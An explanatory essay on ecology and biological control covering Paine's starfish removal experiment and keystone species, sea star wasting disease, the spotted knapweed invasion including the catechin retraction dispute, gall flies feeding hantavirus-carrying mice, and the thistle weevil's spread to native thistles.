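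From June 1963 Paine kept a stretch of shore about 8 m long and 2 m from top to bottom free of *Pisaster*. *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) records that he prised the starfish off with a crowbar. He left an adjacent stretch alone as a control, and from time to time counted the larger animals and seaweeds along lines across both.

The control stretch looked the same throughout, with a band of mussels and barnacles in the middle of the shore and a more varied community below it. In the cleared stretch, acorn barnacles covered 60–80% of the available space by September. By the following June, young mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the seaweeds were disappearing, and the chitons and larger limpets moved away for lack of space and food. The number of species fell from 15 to 8.

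A forecast based only on who eats whom would have predicted an increase in the starfish's prey. The mussels increased but the chitons did not, although one chiton species had supplied the starfish with about as much energy as the mussels had. In the terms of the seal calculation, the chitons lost more indirectly to the mussels than they gained directly from losing a predator. Anemones also declined, and a sponge and the sea slug that fed on it were displaced, although *Pisaster* ate none of these.

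One cleared stretch and one control are weak evidence for a general claim, since the two might have diverged for some other reason. Later experiments make this unlikely. Menge (1994), in *The Keystone Species Concept*, reports comparable results from four wave-exposed headlands in Oregon and Washington. Paine's other evidence was weaker. He found 45 species in a Gulf of California food web, where a different starfish is the top predator, and 8 in a Costa Rican food web without such a predator. But these shores differ in many other ways, and he observed the Costa Rican one for only five days.

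### Why a census would have missed the starfish

Top predators usually make up a small part of a community's weight, so they rank near the bottom in abundance. Lafferty and Suchanek list the contents of 54 samples of mussel bed from the Washington coast, taken in 1974–76. Of 389,271 individual animals and plants, 27,018 were the dominant mussel and three were *Pisaster*. These figures exaggerate the starfish's rarity, because it is scarce inside mussel beds and each sample covered only about 0.1 m². Still, such a list gives no sign that the starfish determines how far down the shore the mussels grow.

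Studying the diet of *Pisaster* would have helped only a little in predicting the effect of removing it. The starfish ate mostly barnacles by number, but barnacles gave it only about a third as much energy as either mussels or chitons. Neither measure shows which prey would take over the rock if the starfish stopped eating it. Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996) point out in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* that a prey species can even be rare in a predator's diet because the predator has already eaten most of it.

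*Interaction strengths in food webs* (Berlow, Neutel and colleagues, 2004) makes the general point that heavy feeding does not reliably predict a large effect on the prey. Here the effect depends on the predator feeding heavily on the species that would otherwise win the competition for space. Before he removed any starfish, Paine had seen that they were abundant in a band just below the mussel beds, which suggested to him that they set the mussels' lower limit. He correctly forecast the direction of the change because he had looked at how the prey competed with one another as well as what the predator ate.

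### Keystone species and the community importance index

Paine named *Pisaster* a keystone species in 1969, after the wedge-shaped stone that holds an arch together. According to Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on 'Keystone Species'* (2024), the ecologist Estella Leopold had suggested that the idea deserved an evocative name. He meant a predator that prefers to eat, and so holds back, a species that would otherwise dominate. Power and colleagues, who included Paine, widened the term to any species whose effect on its community is large, and disproportionately large relative to its abundance. To measure this they proposed an index of community importance:

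CI = [(t with the species − t without it) / t with the species] × (1/p)

Here t is any measurable trait of the community, such as the number of species or the amount of plant growth, and p is the species' abundance before removal, usually as a share of the community's biomass. The bracket gives the proportion of the trait lost when the species is removed, and dividing by p adjusts this for the species' abundance.

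Suppose that *Pisaster* made up 1% of the biomass on Paine's stretch of shore. Its removal reduced the number of species by (15 − 8)/15, or 0.47, and dividing by 0.01 gives an index of about 47. A value near 1 would mean that the species mattered about as much as its abundance suggests, as it would if a species with 47% of the biomass caused the same loss. A value near zero means that the removal changed little, and a negative value means that the measured trait increased.

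The 1% share is only an illustration, and the index is sensitive to it. The starfish would score 9 at a 5% share and 467 at 0.1%. For a very rare species, even a trivial effect can produce a high score, so Power and colleagues also require the total effect to be large. They give the example of a cold virus that made wildebeest sneeze. Its effect might far exceed what its tiny biomass would suggest, but it would not be a keystone. They thought it too early to set a numerical threshold for either condition.

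The index also depends on which trait is measured. Paine noted in 1966 that he had no data on the smallest animals, which live among the threads that anchor mussels to the rock. With those animals included, Lafferty and Suchanek put the total at about 45 species where *Pisaster* is present, counting those attached to other organisms, and at more than 300 where it is nearly absent and mussel beds have formed.

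| Species counted | With the starfish | Without it | Index at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger species living on the rock | 15 | 8 | 47 |
| All species, including those in mussel beds | about 45 | about 300 | about −570 |

By the second count, removing the starfish greatly increases diversity, but the comparison is uneven. The 300 include burrowing and crawling animals, while the 45 appear to be mainly attached species, and the mussel-bed samples came from several places and heights on the shore. Only about 90 of the mussel-bed species are attached, though that is still twice 45. Mussel beds also grew in the middle of Paine's control stretch, so many of the extra species probably already lived a few metres up the shore. Removing the starfish may have given them more room without adding many species to the shore as a whole.

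By 2016, other works had cited Paine's paper more than 2,900 times, usually for the general claim that predators increase diversity. Lafferty and Suchanek found that only 1% of these works mentioned that he had counted the species that occupy the rock itself.

### Where the starfish is not a keystone

Menge and his colleagues studied the same starfish at two places on the Oregon coast, Boiler Bay and Strawberry Hill, each with a wave-exposed and a sheltered site. In 1990 and 1991 they moved clumps of 50 mussels into plots with and without starfish and recorded how long the mussels survived. At the exposed site at Strawberry Hill, all the mussels died within two weeks. At the sheltered site at Boiler Bay, they took more than a year to die.

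Removing the starfish changed what grew back on the rock only at the exposed site at Strawberry Hill, where a smaller mussel species took over the space within nine months. Young mussels settled and grew there unusually fast. At the other sites few young mussels arrived, so the starfish had little to hold back. At one sheltered site, sand also regularly buried the shore and killed mussels whether or not there were starfish. Power and colleagues report that some of the contrasting sites were only tens of metres apart.

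*Keystone Predation and Interaction Strength* reports that starfish ate mussels intensively at both exposed and sheltered sites, which seems to conflict with this. Both findings can hold if mussels take over only where enough young ones arrive. Starfish in a sheltered cove may then eat nearly every mussel and still have little effect on the community, because the mussels would not have dominated even without starfish.

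The same experiment also removed whelks, predatory snails that drill into mussels. Whelks had an important effect on mussel survival only where starfish were absent. Removing whelks alone would therefore have made them seem unimportant, even though they would matter on a shore that later lost its starfish. Other predators do not always make up for a loss, though. In Paine's cleared stretch, whelks became 10 to 20 times denser, which probably slowed the mussels but did not stop them. At Strawberry Hill, whelks halted the smaller mussel's increase after 14 months.

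Location matters on a larger scale too. Mary Power, a former student of Paine's, told Quanta Magazine that he called *Pisaster* "just another sea star" in Alaska, beyond the range of the mussel it prefers. Even where *Pisaster* is a keystone, it does not control all its prey. The ecologist Sarah Gravem found that a different starfish, *Leptasterias*, controls a common shore snail that *Pisaster* also eats, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

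Ecologists have had little success in recognising keystone species without removing them. Menge's group surveyed 17 examples and found that none of 11 proposed traits of predators, prey or habitats reliably separated keystone predation from cases in which several predators together control the prey. Power and colleagues doubted that ecologists could ever compile a field guide to keystone species from their traits alone.

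Removal experiments have limits. Testing every species in a community of 15 would take 15 experiments, and testing every pair would take another 105. Some effects also take years to become clear. Kangaroo rats strongly influenced the vegetation in an American desert, but researchers had to keep them out for more than ten years to see this, and by then the project's funding had ended. Each result is specific to the place, the period and the other species present.

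Many ecologists have called species keystones without measuring anything. Ishana Shukla, then a graduate student, searched more than 50 years of publications and found 230 species that 157 studies had described as keystones. Menge told Quanta Magazine that the field doesn't hold anyone to a standard for using the label. A list compiled this way shows which species ecologists consider important, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if one disappeared.

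### Sea otters, urchins and kelp

Hunters removed a predator on a scale no experimenter could arrange when they killed sea otters for their fur until the animals had vanished from much of the North Pacific coast. In 1974 James Estes and John Palmisano compared places with and without otters. Otters eat sea urchins, which graze on kelp, the large brown seaweed that forms underwater forests. Without otters, urchins could multiply and strip the kelp, and the species that depend on it lost their habitat. Lafferty and Suchanek recount that Estes had planned to study how the ecosystem affected the otters, until Paine persuaded him to study the reverse.

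This evidence comes from comparing places with and without otters, which is weaker than an experiment because the places may differ in other respects. The effect also varies. Where plenty of loose kelp drifts along the seabed, urchins can live on that and leave the growing plants alone, so counting urchins would not be enough to forecast the loss of a kelp forest.

### Starfish wasting disease

In June 2013 starfish began dying in huge numbers along the Pacific coast of North America. Their arms twisted and dropped off, and the animals decayed within days. The outbreak spread from Mexico to Alaska and affected more than 20 species, including *Pisaster*. UC Santa Cruz's *Sea Star Wasting Disease* notes similar die-offs in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but none as large or widespread. *Pisaster* was very common before 2013, and *Decreased Temperature Facilitates Short-Term Sea Star Wasting Disease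 Survival* describes it as uncommon or absent at most of its former sites afterwards.

Researchers at first suspected a virus. Hewson (2014) found more of it in sick starfish than in healthy ones, but also detected it in museum specimens from 1942, so it had been on the coast for decades before the outbreak. Later work refuted the viral explanation.

In 2025 Prentice, Crandall and colleagues reported a bacterial cause of sea star wasting in sunflower stars, the species most susceptible to the disease (*Vibrio pectenicida strain FHCF-3 is a causative agent of sea star wasting*). Tissue or body fluid from sick animals transmitted the disease, but not after being heated or filtered finely enough to remove bacteria. Genetic sequencing then pointed to one species of *Vibrio*, which the researchers grew in pure culture and injected into 20 apparently healthy stars. Nineteen died, while all 20 that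 received heat-killed bacteria survived. This is strong evidence that the bacterium causes the disease in sunflower stars, but it does not settle what killed *Pisaster*. UC Santa Cruz describes the bacterium as a cause in sunflower stars only.

The disease killed billions of sunflower stars, and the species has functionally disappeared from much of its southern range. Prentice and colleagues link this to a surge in urchins and a widespread loss of kelp, much as happens when otters are lost. The cause of the kelp loss is harder to isolate here, because warm water can harm kelp directly and may also make the disease worse. If otters and sunflower stars both limit urchin numbers, losing the stars should matter most where hunters had already removed the otters.

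The outbreak repeated Paine's removal of *Pisaster* along most of a coastline. Marine biologists told the press that losing the starfish would be disastrous for the shore's diversity. Lafferty and Suchanek replied that someone who counted the species in mussel beds might see the loss as a benefit, and in 2016 they thought it was too early to know what would happen. Menge's results imply that mussels should spread down the shore at exposed sites where many young mussels settle, and that sheltered sites should change much less, so a single forecast for the whole coast would probably be wrong.

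The outbreak is also a poorer test than Paine's experiment. Paine removed one species completely and had an untouched stretch of shore alongside for comparison. The disease left some *Pisaster* alive, killed many other kinds of starfish, and affected most of the coast at once. Researchers therefore have to compare each shore mainly with its own past, which is possible only where counts began before 2013.

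## Spotted knapweed in North America: lost enemies, root chemicals and gall flies

Spotted knapweed (*Centaurea maculosa*, or *C. stoebe* in some newer works) is not dominant or even common in its native Europe, so a forecaster who judged it by its behaviour there would have thought it harmless. It reached North America in the late 1800s, probably in alfalfa seed, and Callaway and Ridenour (2004) report in *Novel weapons* that it occupied more than 7 million acres (2.8 million hectares) of the United States. Montana is the centre of the invasion.

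Ecologists have proposed two main explanations for the difference. The plant may have left its natural enemies behind, or its roots may release chemicals that North American plants cannot tolerate. From the 1970s, researchers released gall flies, which are among those enemies, to control it. The flies failed to do so and became winter food for mice that carry a deadly virus.

### Enemy release

Keane and Crawley (2002), in *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis*, define enemy release as a decrease in regulation by herbivores and other natural enemies, which lets an introduced plant spread and multiply rapidly. For this to explain an invasion, the plant must have lost enemies that limited its population at home. Local insects and diseases must also harm it less than they harm native plants, or it gains no competitive advantage.

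There is good evidence that introduced plants lose enemies. In 2003 Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared the fungi and viruses recorded on 473 plant species in their native Europe and in the United States, where they now grow wild. The average species had 84% fewer fungi and 24% fewer viruses in its new range. Species that had lost more of their pathogens were also more widely reported as harmful. Torchin and Mitchell (2004) summarised the same study as showing that the plants escaped over 90% of their pathogens, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for viruses. But their wider review also found that introduced plants generally escape more than half of their parasites.

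The advantage an introduced plant gains from leaving its enemies behind shrinks over time. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*, studied 124 plant species and found that those introduced 400 years ago had six times as many pathogens as those introduced 40 years ago. A forecast that assumes an introduced plant has few enemies may therefore hold for decades before it fails.

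It is less clear that losing enemies makes a plant invasive. Colautti (2004) argues against any simple relationship between enemy release and an invader's vigour, abundance or impact. A 2016 conference review, *What do we know about the role of enemy release*, found that studies comparing a species at home and abroad generally support the enemy release hypothesis, while those comparing introduced and native plants in the same community generally do not. Both results can be true of the same plant. Suppose that insects eat 30% of its leaves in Europe and 10% in America, but also eat 10% of the leaves of the American plants around it. The plant has escaped two-thirds of the damage but has no advantage over its neighbours.

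Keane and Crawley point out that successes in biological control do not directly test the hypothesis, even though the method reunites a plant with its enemies. An imported insect might suppress a weed that owed its success to something else, such as overgrazed land. Failures are ambiguous too. By 2004, people had released 13 insect species against spotted knapweed without controlling it, and Callaway and Ridenour took this as a sign that the loss of specialist insects was only a minor reason for the plant's success. But the insects that mattered most in Europe might not have been among the 13, or the plant's main enemies there might not have been insects.

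Some evidence suggests that the soil helps explain the invasion. In 2004 Callaway and colleagues grew spotted knapweed in soils from its native and introduced ranges. *How invasive plants get that way*, in The Scientist, reported their conclusion that the plant changes the soil organisms of its new range in ways that benefit it. A forecast based only on leaf-eating insects would have missed this effect. The plant may also have changed since it arrived. In 2008 Ridenour and colleagues reported that American plants were better competitors than European ones and better defended. This conflicts with one version of the enemy release hypothesis, which predicts that introduced plants become more competitive by giving up defences they no longer need.

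### Growing knapweed with grasses from two continents

The other explanation, the novel weapons hypothesis, is that some invaders succeed by releasing chemicals that the resident species have never encountered. Ecologists use the term allelopathy for a plant's effect on other plants through the chemicals it releases. Neighbours that have lived with a plant for thousands of years may have evolved tolerance to its chemicals, so the same roots could be harmless in Europe and toxic in America.

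The idea grew out of work on a close relative, diffuse knapweed (*C. diffusa*). In the foothills of the Caucasus, Callaway noticed that this plant lived alongside grasses of the same genera that it outcompeted in North America. Callaway and Aschehoug (2000), in *Invasive plants versus their new and old neighbors*, tested whether the grasses or the place explained the difference. They collected seeds of diffuse knapweed and several grasses in the Caucasus, and grew the knapweed in pots of sand with either those grasses or related North American ones. They added a little activated carbon to some pots, because carbon binds organic molecules and should remove much of what the roots release.

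The knapweed reduced the growth of the American grasses by about 70% more than that of the Caucasian ones. Adding carbon sharply reduced its effect on the American grasses but did not help the Caucasian ones. The knapweed also interfered with the American grasses' uptake of phosphorus, tracked with a radioactive form of the element, and carbon did not change this. The experiment is therefore evidence that the knapweed harms American grasses in at least two ways, only one of which looks like poisoning.

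In a similar experiment, Ridenour and Callaway, in *The relative importance of allelopathy in interference*, grew spotted knapweed with Idaho fescue, a native American grass. The fescue grew 85% larger when the sand contained carbon, but the knapweed still outperformed it. If the carbon removed all of the knapweed's chemicals, competition for water and nutrients alone would have been enough for the knapweed to outperform the fescue in these pots.

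Carbon binds many substances, so experiments with it cannot show which one did the harm. Another laboratory later suggested that microbes living inside the plants might explain the early results with carbon. If so, the difference between continents would remain, but its cause would be different.

### The catechin dispute

In 2002 and 2003 Harsh Bais, Jorge Vivanco and colleagues at Colorado State University reported that spotted knapweed's roots release both mirror-image forms of a compound called catechin, and that one of them, (−)-catechin, kills other plants. According to The Scientist's *Phytotoxins clear the way*, they found more than twice as much of it in invaded American soils as in European ones. European grasses resisted it better than American grasses of the same genus. The results appeared in *Science*, the New York Times covered them, and a company licensed one of the team's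 root chemicals as a herbicide.

Other researchers found much less catechin. Brunk, Marrs and colleagues (2005), in *New techniques and findings in the study of a candidate allelochemical*, measured how much individual plants released into liquid and found up to a hundred times less than earlier reports. Pollock (2009) compares the published ranges, which were 83–185 micrograms per millilitre from Bais and colleagues, 0–2.4 from the critics, and 5–35 and 0–113 from other groups. The lowest value from Bais and colleagues is about 35 times the critics' highest.

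Soil measurements differed even more. In 2005 Laura Perry, Vivanco and colleagues reported an average of 1,550 micrograms of catechin per gram of soil near mature knapweed. Blair, Nissen and Brunk (2006), in *A Lack of Evidence for an Ecological Role of the Putative Allelochemical*, found no more than 1 microgram per gram in any sample, and doubted that so little could harm a plant. In 2007 *Concentrations of the allelochemical (±)-catechin in Centaurea maculosa soils*, by Perry's group, reported catechin in only 20 of 402 samples, although at one site on one occasion every sample contained a great deal. The group also found large quantities in two sets of blanks, which are samples processed the same way but without soil extract and should contain no catechin, so some of the catechin was coming from the laboratory. The earlier studies that reported high levels had not included blanks.

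*Intraspecific and Interspecific Interactions Mediated by a Phytotoxin, (-)-Catechin* (Weir, Bais and Vivanco, 2009) is the retraction notice for a 2003 paper, which Weir and Vivanco withdrew. They explain that some of their purchased catechin contained 2,4-D, a common herbicide, which may have killed the test plants if they had used that batch. They called the toxicity results "meaningless". Vivanco's laboratory later failed to detect any catechin from knapweed roots grown in culture, and the 2002 paper was retracted over Bais's strong objection. The *Science* paper has not been retracted, but according to *Soil Biota Reduce Allelopathic Effects of the Invasive Eupatorium adenophorum*, a correction now states that nobody could reproduce the high and consistent soil concentrations it reported.

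After a team in the next building had trouble finding catechin, Perry re-examined her 2005 samples and concluded that someone had tampered with them. Retraction Watch's *Sample tampering leads to plant scientist’s 7th retraction* reports that an investigation blamed an unnamed third party. Its *NSF investigation of high-profile plant retractions ends in two debarments* (2015) reports that a university committee concluded that Bais had intentionally fabricated data and that Vivanco had kept using results after learning they were false. The US National Science Foundation barred both from federal funding, for less than two years each after an appeal. Bais denied the allegations and appealed to a federal court. He pointed out that the foundation's final decision called his misconduct unintentional, and said that about 20 independent publications had found that knapweed secretes catechin and that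 it is toxic. Vivanco said that he had cooperated fully with a process that corrected the literature.

Bais is right that other researchers have found catechin to be toxic, but the effect depends heavily on conditions. The 2008 paper *Phytotoxic Effects of (±)-Catechin In vitro, in Soil, and in the Field*, co-authored by Callaway, reported harm to plants in all three settings. At one site described by Pollock, catechin greatly reduced the growth of a native wildflower in open grassland, while the same dose had no effect under nearby trees. When some of the same researchers sterilised a soil in which catechin had harmed plants, the catechin no longer harmed them and even promoted growth, perhaps because it acts through soil microbes. Another group found only weak toxicity at concentrations far above those in the field.

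Researchers often test a suspected chemical on seedlings on filter paper. *Taking Ecological Function Seriously* criticizes this method because all of the chemical reaches the roots, while in soil some of it sticks to particles and microbes break some of it down. The paper applies this criticism to catechin and also to 8-hydroxyquinoline, which Vivanco, Callaway and others proposed in 2004 as the chemical diffuse knapweed uses against neighboring plants.

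The experiments with grasses from two continents don't depend on catechin, so their results still stand. They show that diffuse knapweed harms American grasses more than Caucasian ones in pots, but they don't identify the cause. Little evidence remains for the claim that catechin drives the spotted knapweed invasion, yet *Understanding the Influence of Secondary Metabolites in Plant Invasion Strategies*, a 2024 review, still repeats the doubled soil concentrations and calls the evidence compelling.

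The claim also influenced how people saw the weed. An article from the University of Colorado (2011) lists the *Science* paper among the research behind a prevailing view that knapweed was wiping out prairie and farmland and that herbicides were the best response. It features Tim Seastedt, an ecologist who had studied knapweeds for about 14 years and whose work with weevils contradicted that view.

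### What the two hypotheses can predict

A forecaster could check for enemy release before an introduction by listing a plant's enemies at home and asking which would come with it, but most introduced plants lose enemies and few become invasive. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 introduced species will become invasive, and that 95% of those leave most of their enemies behind, compared with 80% of the others. Then 815 species would leave most of their enemies behind, and 95 of them, or about 12%, would become invasive, compared with 10% of all the species. The degree of release may be more useful than its presence, since Mitchell and Power found that it was related to harm, but they measured both after the plants had spread.

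The novel weapons hypothesis suggests a way to screen plants before importing them. Researchers could grow a plant with species from its old and new ranges, as Callaway and Aschehoug did, and see whether the new neighbours suffer more. But their plant was already a noxious weed. To show that the test predicts invasions, researchers would also have to repeat it on introduced plants that stayed harmless and find that most of them do not harm new neighbours more than old ones. Having chemicals that are new to a region does not by itself mark a plant as a likely invader, because almost any foreign plant will have some. Callaway and Ridenour note that researchers have identified more than 100,000 small molecules in plants, many of which seem to occur in a single species.

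They also considered whether a plant with a novel weapon should succeed from the start, with no lag phase. But they added that such plants might have a lag for other reasons, so a lag would not count against the hypothesis. This makes the prediction of little use for forecasting.

The idea works better where the chemical is known and its effect is strong. Jeschke (2012) extends it to animals, with the cane toad's poison as an example. A simple test of the poison on native predators would have given a warning.

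The two explanations for spotted knapweed's invasion are hard to separate because both could be true, and the plant may also have evolved since it arrived. According to *Novel weapons and invasion* (2009), no earlier experiment had used a single invasive species to compare how much the invader had changed with how poorly its new neighbours were prepared for it. In the 1880s, the best available predictor might have been the plant's behaviour in another country it had already invaded, if there had been one.

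### Gall flies, deer mice and hantavirus

Researchers released two species of European gall fly, *Urophora affinis* and *U. quadrifasciata*, in North America in the early 1970s. The flies lay eggs in the immature flower heads of spotted and diffuse knapweed. The larvae make the plant form galls, swellings of tissue in the seed heads, and stay there from September to June. After more than 30 years, the flies still attacked only knapweed. They cut its seed production substantially, but the weed continued to spread, possibly because it makes far more seeds than there are places for seedlings to grow. The flies spread with it and reached densities many times higher than in Europe.

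*Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations* (Pearson and Callaway, 2006) describes how deer mice, a native species, learned to open the seed heads and eat the gall fly larvae inside. In areas with plenty of knapweed, the larvae make up at least half of the mice's diet in most months and 85% in the key winter months, when mouse numbers normally fall for lack of food. Deer mice are the main carriers of Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that can infect people who breathe in dust contaminated by the animals. The resulting lung disease kills 37% of those who develop it.

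The researchers chose eight sites across more than 5,000 km² of western Montana. At each they laid out three one-hectare grids, one where knapweed covered less than 2% of the ground and two where it covered more than 20%. They set 100 live traps on each grid for four days every spring from 2001 to 2003, and tested the blood of the adult mice for antibodies to the virus, which show that an animal is or has been infected. In most years, the grids with dense knapweed had more than 200 larvae per half square metre, and the others had fewer than 25.

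| Finding | Spring 2001, after the 2000 drought | Springs 2002 and 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Larvae available over the winter on infested grids | 70% below other years | Normal |
| Mice on infested grids, compared with the others | No difference | About twice as many |
| Mice with antibodies, compared with the others | Much smaller difference | More than three times as many |

Dense knapweed might shelter mice as well as feed them, and comparing infested with uninfested ground cannot separate the two effects. But drought in the spring of 2000 stopped many knapweed plants from flowering, which cut the number of larvae, while the plants' leaves covered as much ground as before. The extra mice disappeared the following spring, so food was the likelier cause. Weather also affects deer mouse numbers directly, but it would have affected neighbouring grids in much the same way. A separate study in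 Montana found the same pattern from 1999 to 2001, and in a five-year experiment, mice declined where researchers removed the knapweed and its flies.

The evidence on infection is weaker. The heavily infested grids had twice as many mice but three times as many infected mice, which suggests that the proportion infected was also about one and a half times as high. That difference in proportion narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.065), and the difference in the number of infected mice barely reached it (P = 0.049). In each year the researchers caught no mice on one or two of the eight lightly infested grids, so they could not calculate a proportion there. The gap in infected mice looked smaller after the drought, but the change between years was not statistically significant.

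Pearson and Callaway did not measure infections in people. They note that Montana ranked second to New Mexico in cases per head, and that knapweed often grows thickest on disturbed ground near houses. However, the disease was first identified in 1993 in the south-west, where spotted knapweed is uncommon. The flies may have raised the risk to people in Montana, but nobody has shown by how much.

Tests of the flies' host range could not have revealed any of this, because they don't include the animals that might eat the flies. Someone planning the release in 1970 could have asked what might eat millions of larvae that sit in seed heads all winter, and offered some to native mice. No one could have predicted the link to hantavirus, because researchers did not discover the virus until 1993.

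The flies also had a large effect because they did not control the weed. The equations from the first section make a similar prediction. Let s be the fraction of the weed's carrying capacity that remains once the agent has settled, so s = N/K. Setting both growth rates to zero gives P = (r/a)(1 − s) and a = m/(eKs), and together:

P = (erK/m) × s(1 − s)

For agents that differ only in their attack rate, *a*, abundance therefore depends on s(1 − s). The table compares this abundance with that of an agent that removes 95% of the weed.

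| Share of the weed remaining | Number of agents, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 5.3 |
| 80% | 3.4 |
| 95% | 1.0 |

In the equations, an agent that half succeeds is five times as numerous as a very effective one, because the effective one destroys most of its own food. The equations probably understate the problem with gall flies, which destroyed seeds but left most of the plants standing, so they did little to reduce their own food supply.

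Pearson and Callaway concluded that an agent's effectiveness matters as much to safety as its host range, and that agents must suppress a weed enough to reduce their own numbers. This principle is sound but hard to apply before a release. Most agents released against weeds have failed, although they presumably looked promising beforehand. Allowing only effective agents would require the kind of forecast that biocontrol researchers have found hardest to make.

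## The thistle weevil and the reform of biocontrol risk assessment

Researchers first released the European weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* in North America in 1968 to control musk thistle (*Carduus nutans*), a European weed of pastures. Unlike the European gall flies released against knapweed, which harmed no other plant directly, the weevil went on to eat the seeds of native plants. Earlier tests had given reason to expect that it would use native thistles. Both critics and defenders of biocontrol have since cited the case.

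### What the tests had shown

The weevils lay their eggs on thistle flower heads in spring. The larvae burrow in and feed on the tissue that would otherwise produce seed. In the 1960s the entomologist Helmut Zwölfer studied the insect in Europe and wrote three unpublished reports, which Arnett and Louda (2002) summarise in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*. In the wild the weevil used several species of *Carduus* and several of *Cirsium*, a related genus with many native species in North America. In cages the adults strongly preferred musk thistle and accepted most *Cirsium* species only marginally.

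The test plants included just one native American species, wavyleaf thistle. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) report in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* that Zwölfer used it only in feeding trials with adult weevils, so he did not learn whether larvae could develop on it. In a small, early Canadian trial after the release, larvae on a second native species, Flodman's thistle, died 20 times as often as those on musk thistle, but some survived. In Montana in the 1970s, weevils laid eggs on 98–99% of musk thistles and on 22–41% of the wavyleaf thistles growing among them.

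Gassmann and Louda (2001) reviewed these data and judged the spread of the weevil (*Rhinocyllus conicus*) to native thistles "predictable, if not predicted". Researchers knew that the weevil could use *Cirsium*, but not how much of the native thistles' seed it would destroy, because nobody had done studies to measure this. They argued instead that an insect with a strong preference for musk thistle would do little damage to other plants.

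They also accepted some risk. The rules of the 1960s did not require tests on native plants, and Suckling and Sforza (2014) point out in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* that ranchers' interests far outweighed any value people placed on native thistles. In 1984 Zwölfer and his colleague Peter Harris conceded that it was "difficult to present a convincing argument" that native thistles would escape damage, but they described the effects in Canada up to then as negligible.

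### The decline of Platte thistle

Platte thistle grows mainly in the Sand Hills, a region of grassy dunes in Nebraska. Each plant flowers once and dies, and its seeds survive no more than a season in the soil, so each year's seedlings depend on the previous year's seed. Ecologists had studied the insects in the thistle's flower heads at one reserve, Arapaho Prairie, since 1977. Louda (1998), in *Population Growth of Rhinocyllus conicus*, reports that they found no weevils there until 1993, about 20 years after the weevil was introduced to the state. Weevil numbers then rose rapidly there and at a second reserve 330 km away.

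In 1997 Louda and three colleagues described the damage in *Science*. Flower heads with weevils produced about 5 viable seeds each in 1996, while heads without them produced about 35. The weevil had also spread to three of the six native thistle species in Rocky Mountain National Park.

Rose, Louda and Rees (2005), in *Demographic and evolutionary impacts of native and invasive insect herbivores*, combined eleven years of data from Arapaho Prairie into a model of the population. For the number of seeds a flowering plant produces, they estimated:

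seeds = exp(0.37 + 2.02x − 0.02e − 1.96D)

Here x is the natural logarithm of the plant's diameter at the root crown in millimetres, e is the number of weevil eggs on the plant, and D is the damage by native insects. Each additional egg multiplies seed production by exp(−0.02), or 0.98, so a plant with 100 eggs produces about 14% of the seed it otherwise would. Native insects alone cut seed production by about 65%. A plant with both native insects and 100 weevil eggs would therefore produce 0.35 × 0.14, or about 5%, of the seed it would produce with neither.

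According to the model, the weevil could drive Platte thistle extinct. The thistle's numbers in the study plots fell consistently after 1993. A decline at one prairie is weak evidence by itself, since the population had also fluctuated before the weevil came. But earlier experiments had shown that a shortage of seed limits the population there, so losing most of its seed should reduce it.

Pitcher's thistle, a rarer relative that grows around the Great Lakes, is also at risk. Both the United States and Canada list it as threatened. *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened plant* (2005) describes laboratory tests in which the weevils showed no significant preference for musk thistle over Pitcher's thistle. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* reports that this weevil and another, *Larinus planus*, are now damaging Pitcher's thistle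 populations.

### Why the weevil's preference did not protect the thistle

In 1998, Arnett and Louda tested whether the forecast had failed because the weevil had evolved a taste for native thistles, much as the tamarisk beetle evolved a different response to day length. They found that the weevil still had the preference for musk thistle that Zwölfer had measured, after at least 28 generations in North America. They put mating pairs in 32 cages, each with one branch of musk thistle and one of Platte thistle. The weevils laid eggs on musk thistle in 93% of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68%, and laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle. In the field, larvae also grew larger on musk thistle in their first six weeks.

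Musk thistle does not grow alongside Platte thistle in the Sand Hills, so weevils that spread there found only Platte thistle, which they liked less but could breed on. The same could happen wherever a biocontrol programme succeeds, because an agent that destroys most of its target leaves its descendants with mainly less preferred plants.

Timing probably mattered too. Louda found far fewer weevils on wavyleaf thistle than on Platte thistle at the same sites, and she thinks the most likely reason is that Platte thistle flowers three to four weeks earlier, when the weevils are laying their eggs. Wavyleaf thistle, the only native species Zwölfer tested, was therefore the less vulnerable of the two, and a cage test with cut branches could not reveal the effect of flowering time.

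### The cactus moth in Florida

Nobody doubted the host range of the cactus moth *Cactoblastis*. By the 1930s, its use in Australia had shown how thoroughly its caterpillars could destroy prickly pear. In 1957, Caribbean island governments released it against native prickly pears that farmers regarded as weeds. It reached Florida from the islands, either by flying or in cactus plants that nurseries imported from the Dominican Republic.

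Florida has native prickly pears, including the critically endangered *Opuntia spinosissima*. Suckling and Sforza rate the moth's potential effect on this species as massive, the highest level on their five-point scale, and its effects on five other cacti in Florida and the Caribbean as major. The moth is also spreading towards the south-western United States and Mexico, where prickly pears are far more diverse. Suckling and Sforza estimate that it is likely to attack about 87 native cactus species, but think it too early to judge the damage to most of them. Some appear resistant, and a survey of Nevis and St Kitts 50 years after the moth's release found that no cactus species had disappeared.

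Hinz and colleagues argue that the governments should have expected the moth to reach the mainland. The governments acted legally, and each could decide only for its own territory. An insect that can cross the sea needs a risk assessment covering every country it might reach, which cage tests don't provide. Researchers have since looked for natural enemies of the moth. Releasing one might endanger native moths of the same family, and it would harm Australia if the natural enemy spread there.

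### How host-range tests work

Testers cannot try every plant in a country, so in 1974 the entomologist Tony Wapshere proposed that they begin with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards, through its genus and family to more distant plants, until the insect stops feeding. Specialised insects recognise their food by traits such as its chemicals, which related plants tend to share. Of the 132 cases of attack on non-target plants that Hinz and colleagues analysed, 76% involved plants from the weed's own family, which supports Wapshere's approach at the level of families.

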